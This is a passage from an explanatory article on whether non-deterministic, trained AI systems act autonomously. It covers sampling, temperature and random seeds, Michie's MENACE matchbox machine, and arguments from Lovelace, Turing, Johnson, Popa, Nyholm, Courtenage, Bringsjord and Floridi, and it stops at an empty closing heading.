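# Machine responses that no programmer specified: non-determinism, learning and autonomy

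## What "non-deterministic" and "not specified by a programmer" mean

Chatbots and other trained AI systems can answer the same question differently at different times. Their developers wrote a training procedure that adjusted a very large set of numbers, and the systems compute their answers from those numbers. The developers did not write the answers or specify how often each should appear. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether such behaviour makes a machine autonomous. Some hold that the machine still only carries out its design. Others think that learning, or chance inside the machine, makes the behaviour the machine's own. Still others think it does not matter whether the underlying machinery is deterministic. The dispute depends on what "non-deterministic", "specified" and "autonomous" mean, and people use each word in more than one sense.

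### When is the input the same?

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a guide for software developers, shows one of the company's chatbot models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering the same request five times. The request was for a short news excerpt about a journey to Mars. In one answer, a NASA spacecraft entered orbit around Mars after a voyage of more than a year. In another, SpaceX had launched a crew of four the day before.

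These count as two outputs for one input only if the model's weights, the numbers set during training, were the same both times. A company can replace the weights without changing the product's name, so OpenAI labelled each answer with a "system fingerprint", a code for the combination of weights and server configuration in use at the time. All five Mars answers had the same code.

The whole preceding context has to match too, and it includes more than the question. Developers usually put instructions before the conversation; in the Mars demonstration, this was one sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, so someone who asks the same question twice in one conversation gives the model a different input the second time, because the context now includes the first question and its answer. Some chatbots also add stored notes about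 a user from earlier conversations, so two people who type identical words can unknowingly send different inputs.

The response also depends on two conditions the user can't see. One is the random seed, a starting number for the software that makes random choices. The other is the order of the arithmetic. Computers round intermediate results, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is handling. This is one reason responses can still vary at settings meant to remove all randomness.

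A system is deterministic if its complete state and input allow exactly one next output. It is non-deterministic at a given level of description if the state and input, as described at that level, allow more than one. A chatbot is non-deterministic to a user who sees only the words of the question. An engineer who also fixes the weights, the context, the stored notes, the seed and the order of the arithmetic should get the same output every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on variation in language models, explains the difference by what counts as the input. If the input is everything a server is processing at that moment, the server may well be deterministic even though each customer gets answers that vary. Both descriptions are correct, so the claim that a chatbot "is non-deterministic" is incomplete without a level of description.

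### From scores to a draw

A deterministic function assigns exactly one output to each input, as the square-root key on a calculator does. Researchers who study learning agents use the word "policy" for the rule by which an agent goes from what it observes to what it does. A deterministic policy gives one action for each situation. A stochastic policy gives probabilities instead, and the usual notation is

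$$\pi(a \mid s),$$

the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For any one state these probabilities add up to 1.

Because $\pi$ is an ordinary function, the same state always yields the same list of probabilities. Chance enters only when something draws one action from the list, a step that engineers call sampling. Joshi and colleagues write in their abstract that language models implement probability distributions, "not fixed functions", and then, in their first section, that a model "implements a fixed function" from text to a probability distribution. These statements are consistent because the model computes fixed probabilities, and the text that a user receives is a random draw from them.

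For a language model the state is the context so far and the action is the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. As Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, explains, the network ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had 50,257 of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

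Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is.

If a vocabulary has only two options, with scores 2 and 1, the formula at temperature 1 compares $e^2 \approx 7.39$ with $e^1 \approx 2.72$. The first option gets 7.39/10.11, or about 73%, and the second gets 27%. At temperature 0.5 the scores double and the split becomes 88 to 12. At temperature 2 they halve and it becomes 62 to 38. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages. As the temperature falls towards 0, the first option's share approaches 100%. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead always takes the most probable option. Temperature changes how often the less probable options are chosen, but never which option has the highest score.

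In an example from New York University's *Effect of Temperature*, a model has to complete a sentence about the sun shining and the color of the sky. At temperature 0.1 it will probably answer only "blue", while at 2.0 it may also produce "a really peculiar shade of chartreuse today". Users cannot always set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the temperature setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Removing users' control over temperature does not make a model deterministic, since the company that runs it may still sample at a temperature it chooses.

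The random choice of one token can change the rest of an answer, because each drawn token becomes part of the context for the next. Four of the five Mars answers began with "NASA's" and the other with "SpaceX". After that first word the model was continuing different texts, and the stories diverged.

Pietsch also suggests that a language model should output probabilities because the text so far leaves out much of what determines how a person would continue, such as the speaker's psychology and setting. If that is right, a 73-to-27 split reflects what the text leaves open about people's next words and is not evidence that anything in the computer is undetermined.

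### Pseudo-random and physically random

A draw needs a source of chance, and most software uses a pseudo-random generator. This is a deterministic procedure that turns the seed into a sequence of numbers with no visible pattern for anyone who lacks the seed. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7 it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on. Dividing each number by 16 gives a fraction between 0 and 1, and a program can use the fractions to sample from the 73-to-27 split: below 0.73 it takes the first option, otherwise the second. A seed of 7 then gives the first option six times in a row and the second option on the seventh draw, on every run, for ever. (This toy sequence starts again after sixteen numbers. Generators in real use go on for vastly longer.)

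Cohere, a company that sells access to language models, illustrates its seed setting with the request "say a random word". Two consecutive requests with the same seed return the same word, though Cohere warns that a model update may change the result. Most people never encounter the seed. Google Cloud explains in *Content generation parameters* that its service uses a random seed unless the developer fixes one, and that even with a fixed seed it makes only a "best effort" to repeat a response.

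Physical randomness comes from a process in the world, such as electrical noise in a circuit, the decay of a radioactive atom or the tumbling of a die. A tumbling die is unpredictable because nobody knows its exact position and speed, and a detailed enough description might allow only one result. Most physicists think, however, that no fuller description of a radioactive atom would fix when it decays, although some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic. A computer can also take a seed from physical noise and use a formula to generate everything after that.

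A user cannot tell from the output whether it came from a good pseudo-random generator or a physically random source. The difference matters only to arguments that require the future to be truly undetermined. A chatbot that samples with a pseudo-random generator is non-deterministic when described without the seed, and including the seed in the description removes that source of variation.

### Three things a designer can specify

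"Nobody programmed it to do that" can mean that no person wrote the output, that no person wrote the procedure that produced the output, or that no person intended the resulting behaviour.

These do not always occur together in ordinary software. A clerk who mistypes a price into a shop's database has written the output without intending it. A programmer whose calendar goes wrong in leap years wrote every step of the procedure but intended a different result. Conversely, someone can intend a behaviour that they could not have written down. Arthur Samuel, an early machine learning researcher, reported an example in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He gave a computer the rules of checkers (draughts), a sense of direction, and a list of board features that seemed relevant to winning. He left "unknown and unspecified" how much each feature should count, and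 even whether it should count for or against a position. After 8 or 10 hours of play, the program could beat the person who wrote it. Samuel wrote the learning procedure and wanted strong play, but he did not write the moves, and some of them were better than he could have supplied.

The claim that nobody specified a modern chatbot's answer is usually true in the first sense but false in the second, because people wrote the training procedure and the sampling code. Whether it is true in the third sense varies from case to case. A company may want helpful answers in general but have no view about one particular answer and be appalled by another.

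None of this depends on randomness. The four combinations all exist:

| System | Can the output vary, if the seed is not part of the input? | Where the output, or its probability, comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A program that rolls a die | Yes | A programmer wrote "one in six" for each face |
| A fixed table of countries and capitals | No | A programmer typed in every entry |
| A trained image classifier that always gives its top-scoring label | No | Training set the numbers behind the label |
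| A trained language model with sampling | Yes | Training set the numbers behind the probabilities |

The die-rolling program's author cannot predict the result of any run, but did specify everything a person can specify about a die. No one specified which label the classifier would give any particular photograph, even though it always gives the same photograph the same label. So variation in a system's answers is not evidence that nobody specified them, and fixing the random seed does not mean that a programmer specified the learned behaviour.

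### MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes

In 1961 Donald Michie, a British researcher, built an early learning machine that is simple enough to examine completely. It learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and he called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, describes its workings in detail and counts 287 essentially different positions that the opening player can face, treating rotations and mirror images as one, with a matchbox for each. Scroggs (2015), in *MENACE*, a mathematician's account of the machine, puts the number of boxes at 304.

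Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square on the board. To get the machine's move, a person finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The beads run to the front, where a V-shaped partition catches the first to arrive, and that bead's colour gives the move. The contents of a box are therefore a physical form of a stochastic policy. If 4 of 12 beads are white, then $\pi(\text{white} \mid \text{this position})$ is 4/12, assuming the shaking mixes the beads evenly.

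The box for the empty board starts with 12 beads, four each of white, lilac and gold, because symmetry leaves only three different openings: a corner, the middle of an edge, and the centre. Boxes for the machine's second move start with three beads of each colour, those for the third with two and those for the fourth with one. After a game the operator goes back to every box that the game used. For a win, each receives three extra beads of the colour that came out. For a draw, each receives one. For a loss, the operator takes away the bead that came out. If the first game opens in a corner, the opening box changes like this:

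| Result of the game | White (corner) beads | All beads | Chance of a corner opening next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any game | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| Win | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| Draw | 5 | 13 | 38% |
| Loss | 3 | 11 | 27% |

After a win, the other two openings drop from 33% to 27% each, even though their bead counts haven't changed. The boxes for late moves change much faster. If one holds three beads of different colours, a win raises the chance of the successful move from 1/3 to 4/6, while a loss removes the chosen move's only bead, so the machine never makes that move from that position again. Michie wanted this because he thought a late move probably has more to do with the result than an early one. Scroggs explains that a box sometimes ends up empty, in which case MENACE resigns.

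Michie played 220 games against the machine over 16 hours. After about 20 games, it was drawing consistently. When he switched to more unusual openings, he beat it for a while, until the bead counts adjusted.

What did Michie specify? He wrote the update rule, the rewards and the starting counts, and he supplied the random draw. He also fixed the starting probabilities exactly, a third for each opening. He did not write the final probabilities. Those depended on which beads happened to roll forward and on how the human opponent replied. They were not mysterious, however. Anyone with a record of the games could have worked out every bead count by addition and subtraction, so behaviour that no one specified can still be behaviour that someone can fully explain. (With billions of weights instead of a few hundred boxes, the explaining is much harder.)

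Michie specified every step of the learning procedure, but the resulting behaviour was still not quite what he wanted. With a colleague at the computer maker Ferranti, he later simulated the essentials of the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, using a program that stored odds instead of beads. In his example, a move with a probability of 2/5 has odds of 2 to 3, and a win that doubles the odds makes them 4 to 3 and the probability 4/7. When the program learned against an opponent playing at random, it did not reach faultless play in either of two runs. Michie attributed this to rewards and penalties that were too strong, which gave a few early results a lasting effect. He then changed the rule to judge each result against the average of past ones, so that a draw counts as a success for a player that usually loses.

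MENACE's place in the table of die rolls and classifiers also changes as it learns. It starts out choosing moves at random with probabilities that Michie wrote, and training replaces these with probabilities that he did not write. If the operator then stops shaking the boxes and always plays the most numerous colour, which is equivalent to temperature 0, the machine gives the same reply to the same position every time (ties aside), even though no person wrote that reply.

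### Two senses of autonomy

MENACE cannot play unless a person shakes the boxes and handles the beads. The Pegasus program learned in a similar way but played both sides by itself, at about a game a second. It therefore had more operational autonomy than MENACE, meaning the ability to work without direct human control. This ability does not require learning or randomness, since a thermostat has it without either.

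Moral autonomy, unlike engineering autonomy, is the kind of self-government that many philosophers think makes an agent answerable for what it does. The philosophers Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman insist on distinguishing the two. In their view, machines can have engineering autonomy, but moral agency requires the capacity to choose freely how to act, which they attribute only to humans.

Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, objects to both halves of this. Tollon argues that humans never really lose control at the level of design, because even an "autonomous" system goes back to its developers whenever something breaks. That seems to show only that operational autonomy comes in degrees and for stretches of time, whereas Tollon concludes that the term refers to nothing. Tollon's own example needs the term. A military drone acts autonomously from take-off, flies to a target that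 a human programmed into it, and hits civilians because the human made an error. We would not hold the drone responsible. The example supports keeping the two senses separate, since the drone has one without the other.

The objection to the moral sense is that Johnson's version assumes libertarianism, a disputed theory of free will unrelated to the political view of the same name. Libertarians hold that free will exists and that it requires an undetermined future, which means that when a person decides, more than one decision must be possible given everything that has happened up to then.

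Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world. In their view, whether an action is free depends on how it comes about, for instance whether the person acted for their own reasons and without coercion. An action can meet that standard even if the past allowed no other.

Libertarians and compatibilists about free will both define determinism in terms of the world's complete state. That state includes a seed the user cannot see, so a pseudo-random draw does not leave the outcome open in the way libertarians require. Compatibilists do not need the draw, but they would still want to know whether the machine has any reasons of its own to act on.

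## The view that a learning machine still only carries out its design

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a learning machine has no reasons of its own to act on, because people supplied both its aims and its way of learning. They can accept that the machine works without supervision and that its answers vary, but they deny that it has moral autonomy. Their reasoning is much older than machine learning.

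### What Lovelace claimed

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. In Note G she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate a mathematical truth.

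Her claim is about the procedure, so it does not require people to know the results in advance. The same note sets out a way to compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence found in many formulas. Twenty-five cards, each ordering one arithmetical operation, would be enough to compute as many of these numbers as anyone wanted. In the preceding note she imagined people inventing arbitrary laws for the engine to work on and so reaching results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she expected little practical use from this. She was also describing only this one machine, in a passage meant to guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers.

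Alan Turing answered Lovelace in 1950 that machines can take us by surprise, but her defender can accept this. The hundredth Bernoulli number might surprise the person who punched the cards, even though the machine only followed them. The defender can explain learning in the same way. Samuel did not know how to order a computer to play checkers better than he did, but he knew how to order it to adjust the importance of each feature of the board, and the better play followed from that order.

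### Johnson and the "intending to act"

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), turns this thought into an argument about moral agency. She takes five conditions from the theory of action. Behaviour counts as an action, and so as something open to moral judgement, only if:

1. an agent has certain mental states, namely desires, beliefs and an "intending to act";
2. the agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body;
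3. the mental states cause the outward behaviour;
4. the behaviour has an effect in the world;
5. the effect falls on someone who can benefit or suffer from it.

Johnson thinks that computers plausibly satisfy everything on this list except the requirement about mental states. If a signal from a computer turns off a life-support machine, an internal state of the computer causes an outward event and a patient suffers. But she thinks that the computer has no mental states, and that even if we called its internal states "mental", it would still not intend to act.

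She explains what that is with an example of two men, John and Jack. Both believe that a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop, and see a gun within reach. John picks up the gun and shoots, while Jack does nothing. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so Johnson concludes that something else must explain the difference, namely John's intending to act, which comes from his freedom. She admits that the non-deterministic character of human behaviour makes this "somewhat mysterious", but thinks that morality and accountability make no sense without it.

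Non-deterministic computers are an obvious problem for this argument, because if human freedom depends on non-determinism, perhaps a machine can have the same freedom. Johnson's opponents give the example of neural networks, which learn to behave in ways that their programmers cannot comprehend. A model that samples its outputs would be a better example, since a network can be incomprehensible and still deterministic. Johnson grants that some computers may be non-deterministic and therefore "free" in some sense, but she argues that we cannot know whether they are non-deterministic in the way that matters morally, especially as people and computers have such different bodies.

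I take the force of that answer to be limited.

Johnson's argument that nobody can know whether machine non-determinism is like human non-determinism is a good reason not to infer that a machine is free because it is non-deterministic. It does not support her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" autonomous moral agents, since it leaves open the possibility that the two kinds are alike. She needs another premise for that conclusion, and she looks for it in the way people make and use machines.

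### Designer, artefact and user

According to Johnson, a computer system has a kind of intentionality, or directedness at the world, because its designer set it up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A search engine is set up to turn typed words into results, although its programmer did not write out the result for every possible search. The user also has purposes and sets the system going. The designer, the artefact and the user therefore all contribute to what happens through the machine, and Johnson wants moral judgement to cover all three.

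Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that explodes years after a battle, when a child steps on it. Nobody controls the mine at that moment, and neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child. Johnson still thinks it is a mistake to call the mine autonomous, because human intentions explain why it was in the field and why pressure made it explode.

Johnson imagines a program that plants a worm in vulnerable computers and learns from its attempts which approach works best. After a while, neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how the program works. Johnson thinks this changes nothing: "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." In her view, their ignorance means only that they have done something risky.

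But a full description of the mine on the day it left the factory would include how it responds to a footstep, while a full description of the program on its first day would not include the methods it later uses. Those methods depend on the computers it encounters, just as MENACE's final bead counts depended on Michie's play. Johnson could reply that the designer intended this dependence. That is true, and it is a good reason to blame the designer for releasing the program. But the designer's intention explains why the program improves, not why it settled on one method instead of another.

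Johnson also has a practical motive. She worries that talk of independent machine agents obscures the role of the people who build and deploy computers, and encourages the belief that technology develops by its own logic and nobody can change it. This worry is a reason to choose words carefully, but it is not evidence about what a machine is.

### Goals that people supply

Elena Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) supports the view with a premise that does not depend on mysterious freedom. She accepts that some AI systems are autonomous in a fairly rich sense, since they pursue goals under changing conditions and might even set goals. But she argues that any goal a machine sets will be a sub-goal, a step towards something its designers wanted.

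Popa's example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. It recognises warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when the evidence is ambiguous it overestimates the risk and advises the patient accordingly. She thinks this caution makes sense because the designers wanted people to seek help, and that the workings of the software alone do not explain it.

An animal's goals, such as survival and reproduction, are not part of anyone's project. Popa holds that artificial creatures would differ in this respect even if they could breed. Scientists might build them to breed because it costs less than making each generation from scratch, and the offspring would then exist to serve the scientists' purposes. She still allows that machines can have minimal agency. On the account she adopts, a system has it if it is distinct from its surroundings and acts in them by itself according to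 a goal or norm, which can come from people.

Whether Popa's claim can be tested depends on what makes something a sub-goal. If every goal that arises in a designed machine counts as a sub-goal simply because somebody designed the machine, no counterexample is possible. If she means that the machine's goals do in fact serve what the designers wanted, a machine that learned to pursue something else would be a counterexample. The second reading is more interesting, but on that reading we cannot assume in advance that the claim holds for every learning machine.

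Sven Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also grants machines some agency. An automated car pursues a goal using a representation of its surroundings. It follows traffic rules, and people can stop it or change its software. It cannot discuss the reasons for its driving or defend itself against criticism, and Nyholm reserves "responsible agency" for agents that can.

A small child is in a similar position, though a child can do many more kinds of things. Nyholm compares two children. One plays with toys while a parent watches, and the other rakes leaves because a parent said to. The playing child acts individually, but the raking child acts together with the parent, even if the child does most of the work. This is because the parent set the goal and supervises the result. Nyholm thinks the car is like the raking child, because the traveller chooses the destination,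 designers and lawmakers decide about safety and traffic rules, and somebody can still intervene.

Nyholm says we can sensibly hold someone responsible for harm if they knowingly use dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, even though they could not have predicted the harm. But if people completely lost control of a robot and could neither stop nor update it, he says, it would no longer be collaborating with them. His position is quite different from Johnson's because he thinks a machine's dependence comes largely from continuing supervision, so that dependence could end without any change to the machine's design.

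### Design as hidden manipulation

In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Simon Courtenage (2023) traces a machine's dependence to its design. He starts with companies, which we hold responsible although they are not conscious. A machine might have working equivalents of a company's beliefs, desires and knowledge of harm, so its lack of consciousness does not rule out responsibility. But he argues that a machine lacks control over its own will.

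Suppose X wants Z to suffer. X might secretly block every option that would spare Z, and leave Y to choose among the rest. Y can still be responsible, because Y may want to do what Y does. But X might instead plant beliefs and desires in Y's mind that lead Y to harm Z. Y then acts willingly and feels free, yet Courtenage holds that Y is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this "covert nonconstraining control". Courtenage thinks a machine's designer is in the same position as X in the second case.

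He argues that randomness could not free the machine, for two reasons. First, if a random step selects action A over action B, that does not mean the machine intended A. Someone who rolls a die to make a decision has chosen to rely on the die, whereas the machine's designers made that choice for it. Second, the random step selects only among options that the design allows. If X leaves open whether Y will harm Z or a fourth person, Y is no freer than before. The ability to rewrite its own code would not free the machine either, because it would evaluate each change by standards that came from the original design. The argument does not apply to companies, because their human members bring in values that did not come from the founders.

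The analogy is weaker than it looks. Y had a will before X interfered, and we object because X replaced it. A machine has no earlier will for the design to replace, so it is more like someone born with certain dispositions than someone who has been brainwashed. Courtenage also says that a design must control the machine, because otherwise its makers could not be sure that it would achieve their goal. But makers of learning systems often have to work without that assurance. Michie's Pegasus program, for example, did not achieve the faultless play he wanted.

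Courtenage allows that a robot with a very general design might be free enough to be responsible for what it does. His example is a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from the happy people it meets. He compares this with the philosopher Garnett's argument that people can act freely despite the influence of educators and others, provided that the influence stays below some threshold. Courtenage does not say where the threshold for machines would be.

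### The Lovelace Test

Could an experiment show that a machine had originated something? Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed one. They were dissatisfied with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because they thought it encouraged programmers to build tricks. Their alternative depends on what the programmer can explain. Selmer Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment* (2001), states it as follows. An artificial agent A, designed by a person H, passes if and only if:

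1. A produces an output o;
2. o results from processes that A can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error;
3. H cannot explain how A came up with o from the way A is built, the information stored in it and its main functions, and neither could anyone else who knew as much as H and had the same means.

The designer may freeze the system and inspect its parts, and has months, or even a year or two, to come up with an explanation.

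Bringsjord excludes flukes because a faulty memory chip might turn a dull story into a striking one, and the designer might never discover how. That would be an accident and not a sign of creativity, so the agent must be able to produce other stories as good. This requirement allows random sampling, since a machine can repeat a sampling process without repeating the output. But sampling does not help a machine pass the test, because the programmer of a die-rolling program can still explain exactly how a six came about.

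Ordinary programs fail the test because their designers can explain what they produce. Bringsjord imagines that OTTER, a program that proves theorems, settles a question that mathematicians have failed to answer for decades, and that the press calls it brilliant. Its designer could still explain the proof by pointing to the encoded premises, the search algorithm and the rules of inference. Bringsjord's other example is BRUTUS, a story-writing program he built with Ferrucci, which could produce the sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns." Research had suggested that bizarre images hold readers' attention, so the programmers gave BRUTUS a stock of bizarre modifiers, including "bleeding", and a grammar for using them in comparisons. Bringsjord therefore credits the sentence to Ferrucci's work. He also connects the test with free will, arguing that a truly autonomous artificial character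 would pass it and that agents of the standard kind cannot.

Trained networks are a harder case. Mark Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the criticism that nothing could pass Bringsjord's test, because anyone able to build a system could explain its output given enough time, and for a learning system could work out what data it must have learned from. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) suggests instead that generative models trained without supervision come closer to passing. According to WNYC's *The Computer as Artist*, Stephen Thaler believes he has met Bringsjord's standard with his Creativity Machine, a neural network that he disrupts with noise. If he has, it must be because nobody can explain what the network does with the noise, since the noise itself is as easy to explain as a die roll.

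Discussing black boxes in an interview, Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), Bringsjord accepted that developers cannot explain how trained networks work, which seems to satisfy the third condition. But he said that neither AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, nor a car that stays in its lane was a real contender. He said that people already know the function such a system learns to approximate, and that it is simple. He also called the engineering that makes the learning possible "highly premeditated".

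This differs from the test Bringsjord published in 2001, which depended on whether the designer could explain how the output arose. His new answer depends on whether people can define the task. It also does not cover language models that write fiction, because nobody can define the function that leads from a request to a good story. Bringsjord said in the same interview that a novel "of the right sort" would get his attention.

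Another problem with using the test to detect autonomy is that the result depends on what the machine's designers know. If researchers worked out how a network wrote a story, the network would go from passing to failing although nothing inside it had changed. A work can also still belong to its author after someone has explained where it came from. A biographer who traced every image in a novel to the novelist's childhood would not have shown that somebody else wrote it.

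### Does "learned as programmed" prove too much?

People did not choose how they learn. Evolution shaped how their brains learn, and parents and teachers supplied much of what they learned from. If a machine's behaviour is not its own because it learns as it was programmed to, then a person's behaviour seems not to be their own either, because they learn as evolution and upbringing shaped them to. Johnson, Popa and Courtenage would all reject that conclusion about people.

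They reply that evolution, unlike a designer, has no intentions. Johnson bases her argument on the distinction between natural things and things that people made on purpose. Popa says that the goals of living things come from nature and nurture, while designers set the goals of machines. Courtenage's comparison requires a manipulator, and natural selection is not one. It preserved traits that helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it had no aim, so a person who acts is not carrying out evolution's plan.

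This is a good reply if the issue is who should answer for what the machine does. We can ask the people behind a machine to justify themselves, but there is nobody behind evolution to ask. The reply is less convincing as a reason to think the behaviour is not the machine's own. Nyholm mentions an imaginary robot that materialises out of nowhere on a battlefield. Suppose it matched a factory-built robot part for part. The two would do the same things from the same internal causes, though only one would have a designer. If the factory robot has no reasons of its own, it is hard to see how the other could have any. A defender can still insist that origin matters, as it does for a banknote and a perfect forgery. That position is consistent, but it makes autonomy depend on a machine's history rather than on what the machine can do.

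Upbringing is a harder case for the defenders than evolution, because parents have intentions. A couple may want their daughter to be a doctor and choose her schools, books and summer jobs with that in mind. If she becomes a doctor, their plan has succeeded, but her work is still hers. The natural explanation is that her parents influenced her without fixing what she wanted, and that she could have come to reject the plan. If the defenders accept this, they can no longer decide the matter by pointing to a designer's intention. It depends instead on how closely that intention determined what the learner came to want and do. The designers' intentions determined everything a landmine does and nearly everything BRUTUS does. When a system's makers have to study it after training to find out what it has learned, the fact that they designed it does not settle whether it is only carrying out their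 design.

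## The view that learning makes the behaviour the machine's own

Turing (1950) expected that people who taught a machine would often not know what was going on inside it, and he thought this was evidence against Lovelace's view. Later writers used a similar idea to define when a machine counts as an agent in its own right.

### Turing's learning machine

Turing's best-known reply to Lovelace is that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He admitted that this was largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and often got it wrong. He also foresaw the objection that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that surprise requires such an act whether a person, a book or a machine causes it. That is true, but it gives little support to the claim that machines originate anything, since a book can surprise its reader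 without doing so.

His better argument was that people expect no surprises from machines because they assume, as philosophers and mathematicians tend to, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, working out consequences would have no value, and a machine could never tell its maker anything new.

Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. (MENACE, built eleven years later, learns in much this way.) Rewards and punishments carry very little information, so he also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language. The machine might then add rules of its own, for instance after finding that one method was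 quicker than another.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He therefore thought that Lovelace's phrase about what "we know how to order it to perform" sounded strange when applied to a learning machine.

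Lovelace's defender will say that the teacher still knew how to order the machine to learn. Turing put the difficulty as a paradox. The rules of a machine should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so learning should not be able to change them. He answered that those rules never change, and that learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold for a while. He compared this with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws come and go under a constitution that says how to make them. Both sides can accept this description and still disagree about whether the behaviour belongs to whoever wrote the fixed rules or to the system that learned the temporary ones.

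Turing also recommended a random element, but as a way of searching. Suppose we want a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while picking numbers at random would take about 150 tries on average. Turing still preferred the random method for learning, because many different behaviours would satisfy a teacher and a systematic search might begin with a huge stretch that contains none of them. He did not suggest that randomness would make the behaviour the machine's own.

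### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that machines can be moral agents. Their argument depends on "levels of abstraction". A level of abstraction is the set of features, or "observables", that someone takes into account when describing a system. In the imitation game, which Turing devised to address whether machines can think, the observables are typed answers and the time they take, so it makes no difference whether a player has a face. Their research report *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) defends levels as a method of study against critics who wanted philosophers to give them up.

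Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent at a given level if it meets three criteria there:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, and it can act on its surroundings in turn.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, reworked the argument and added examples. He imagines watching various things through a video camera for 30 seconds:

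| What the camera shows | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rock | No | No | No |
| A pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| A postbox | Yes | No | No |
| A thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| The solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| A juggernaut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice, a human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Alice is an agent. "Autonomous" clearly has a special meaning here. A pendulum counts as autonomous because it keeps moving by itself, but a thermostat does not, since it responds only when the temperature changes. Yet a thermostat has operational autonomy, and nobody thinks a pendulum has moral autonomy. The thermostat's "yes" for adaptability is also puzzling. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off by the same rule all winter, and Floridi says elsewhere that even a more elaborate thermostat, which also monitors hospital patients, is adaptable only if it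 can regulate its own criteria.

On this account, a moral agent is an agent whose actions can cause good or evil. Floridi imagines two agents, H and W, caring for a patient in hospital. Both respond to her condition, make decisions without being prompted, and revise their procedures based on earlier successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine, but the observables aren't enough to tell which. Floridi concludes that anyone who calls the human a moral agent must say the same of the machine.

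The story shows that these observables cannot distinguish a human from a machine, but it leaves open whether anything else matters. Johnson would say that the missing feature is intending to act, and Floridi has to explain why he can leave it out.

### MENACE at three levels

The same machine can be an agent at one level of abstraction and not at another. Floridi's main example is MENACE, the matchbox machine that learned to play noughts and crosses.

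Suppose an observer watches one game and sees only the board. MENACE responds to its opponent, so it is interactive. Its choice of move looks non-deterministic, and Floridi counts it as autonomous. But the observer can't tell from one game whether its way of choosing ever changes, so at this level of observation it doesn't count as adaptable or as an agent.

An observer who watches a long series of games will notice that MENACE loses less and less often. At this level, its rule for choosing moves seems to change with experience, so it now meets all three criteria.

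Someone who also looks inside the boxes and reads the operating instructions sees that the instructions never change. The apparently new rule is the old rule applied to new bead counts, so to this observer MENACE is no longer adaptable or an agent.

Floridi's three descriptions fit Turing's answer to the paradox. The rules that seem to change are the temporary ones, and they stop looking like rules once the observer can see the permanent rule that produces them. When the boxes are open, MENACE stops being an agent only because its learning turns out to be record-keeping. This has nothing to do with determinism, since the beads still come out at random.

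Whether a chatbot is adaptable while people use it depends on what the observer can see. A company usually fixes a model's weights before releasing it, so an engineer who can see the weights would not consider it adaptable. A user would consider it adaptable after correcting it early in a long conversation and finding that it remembers the correction.

### "Already free"

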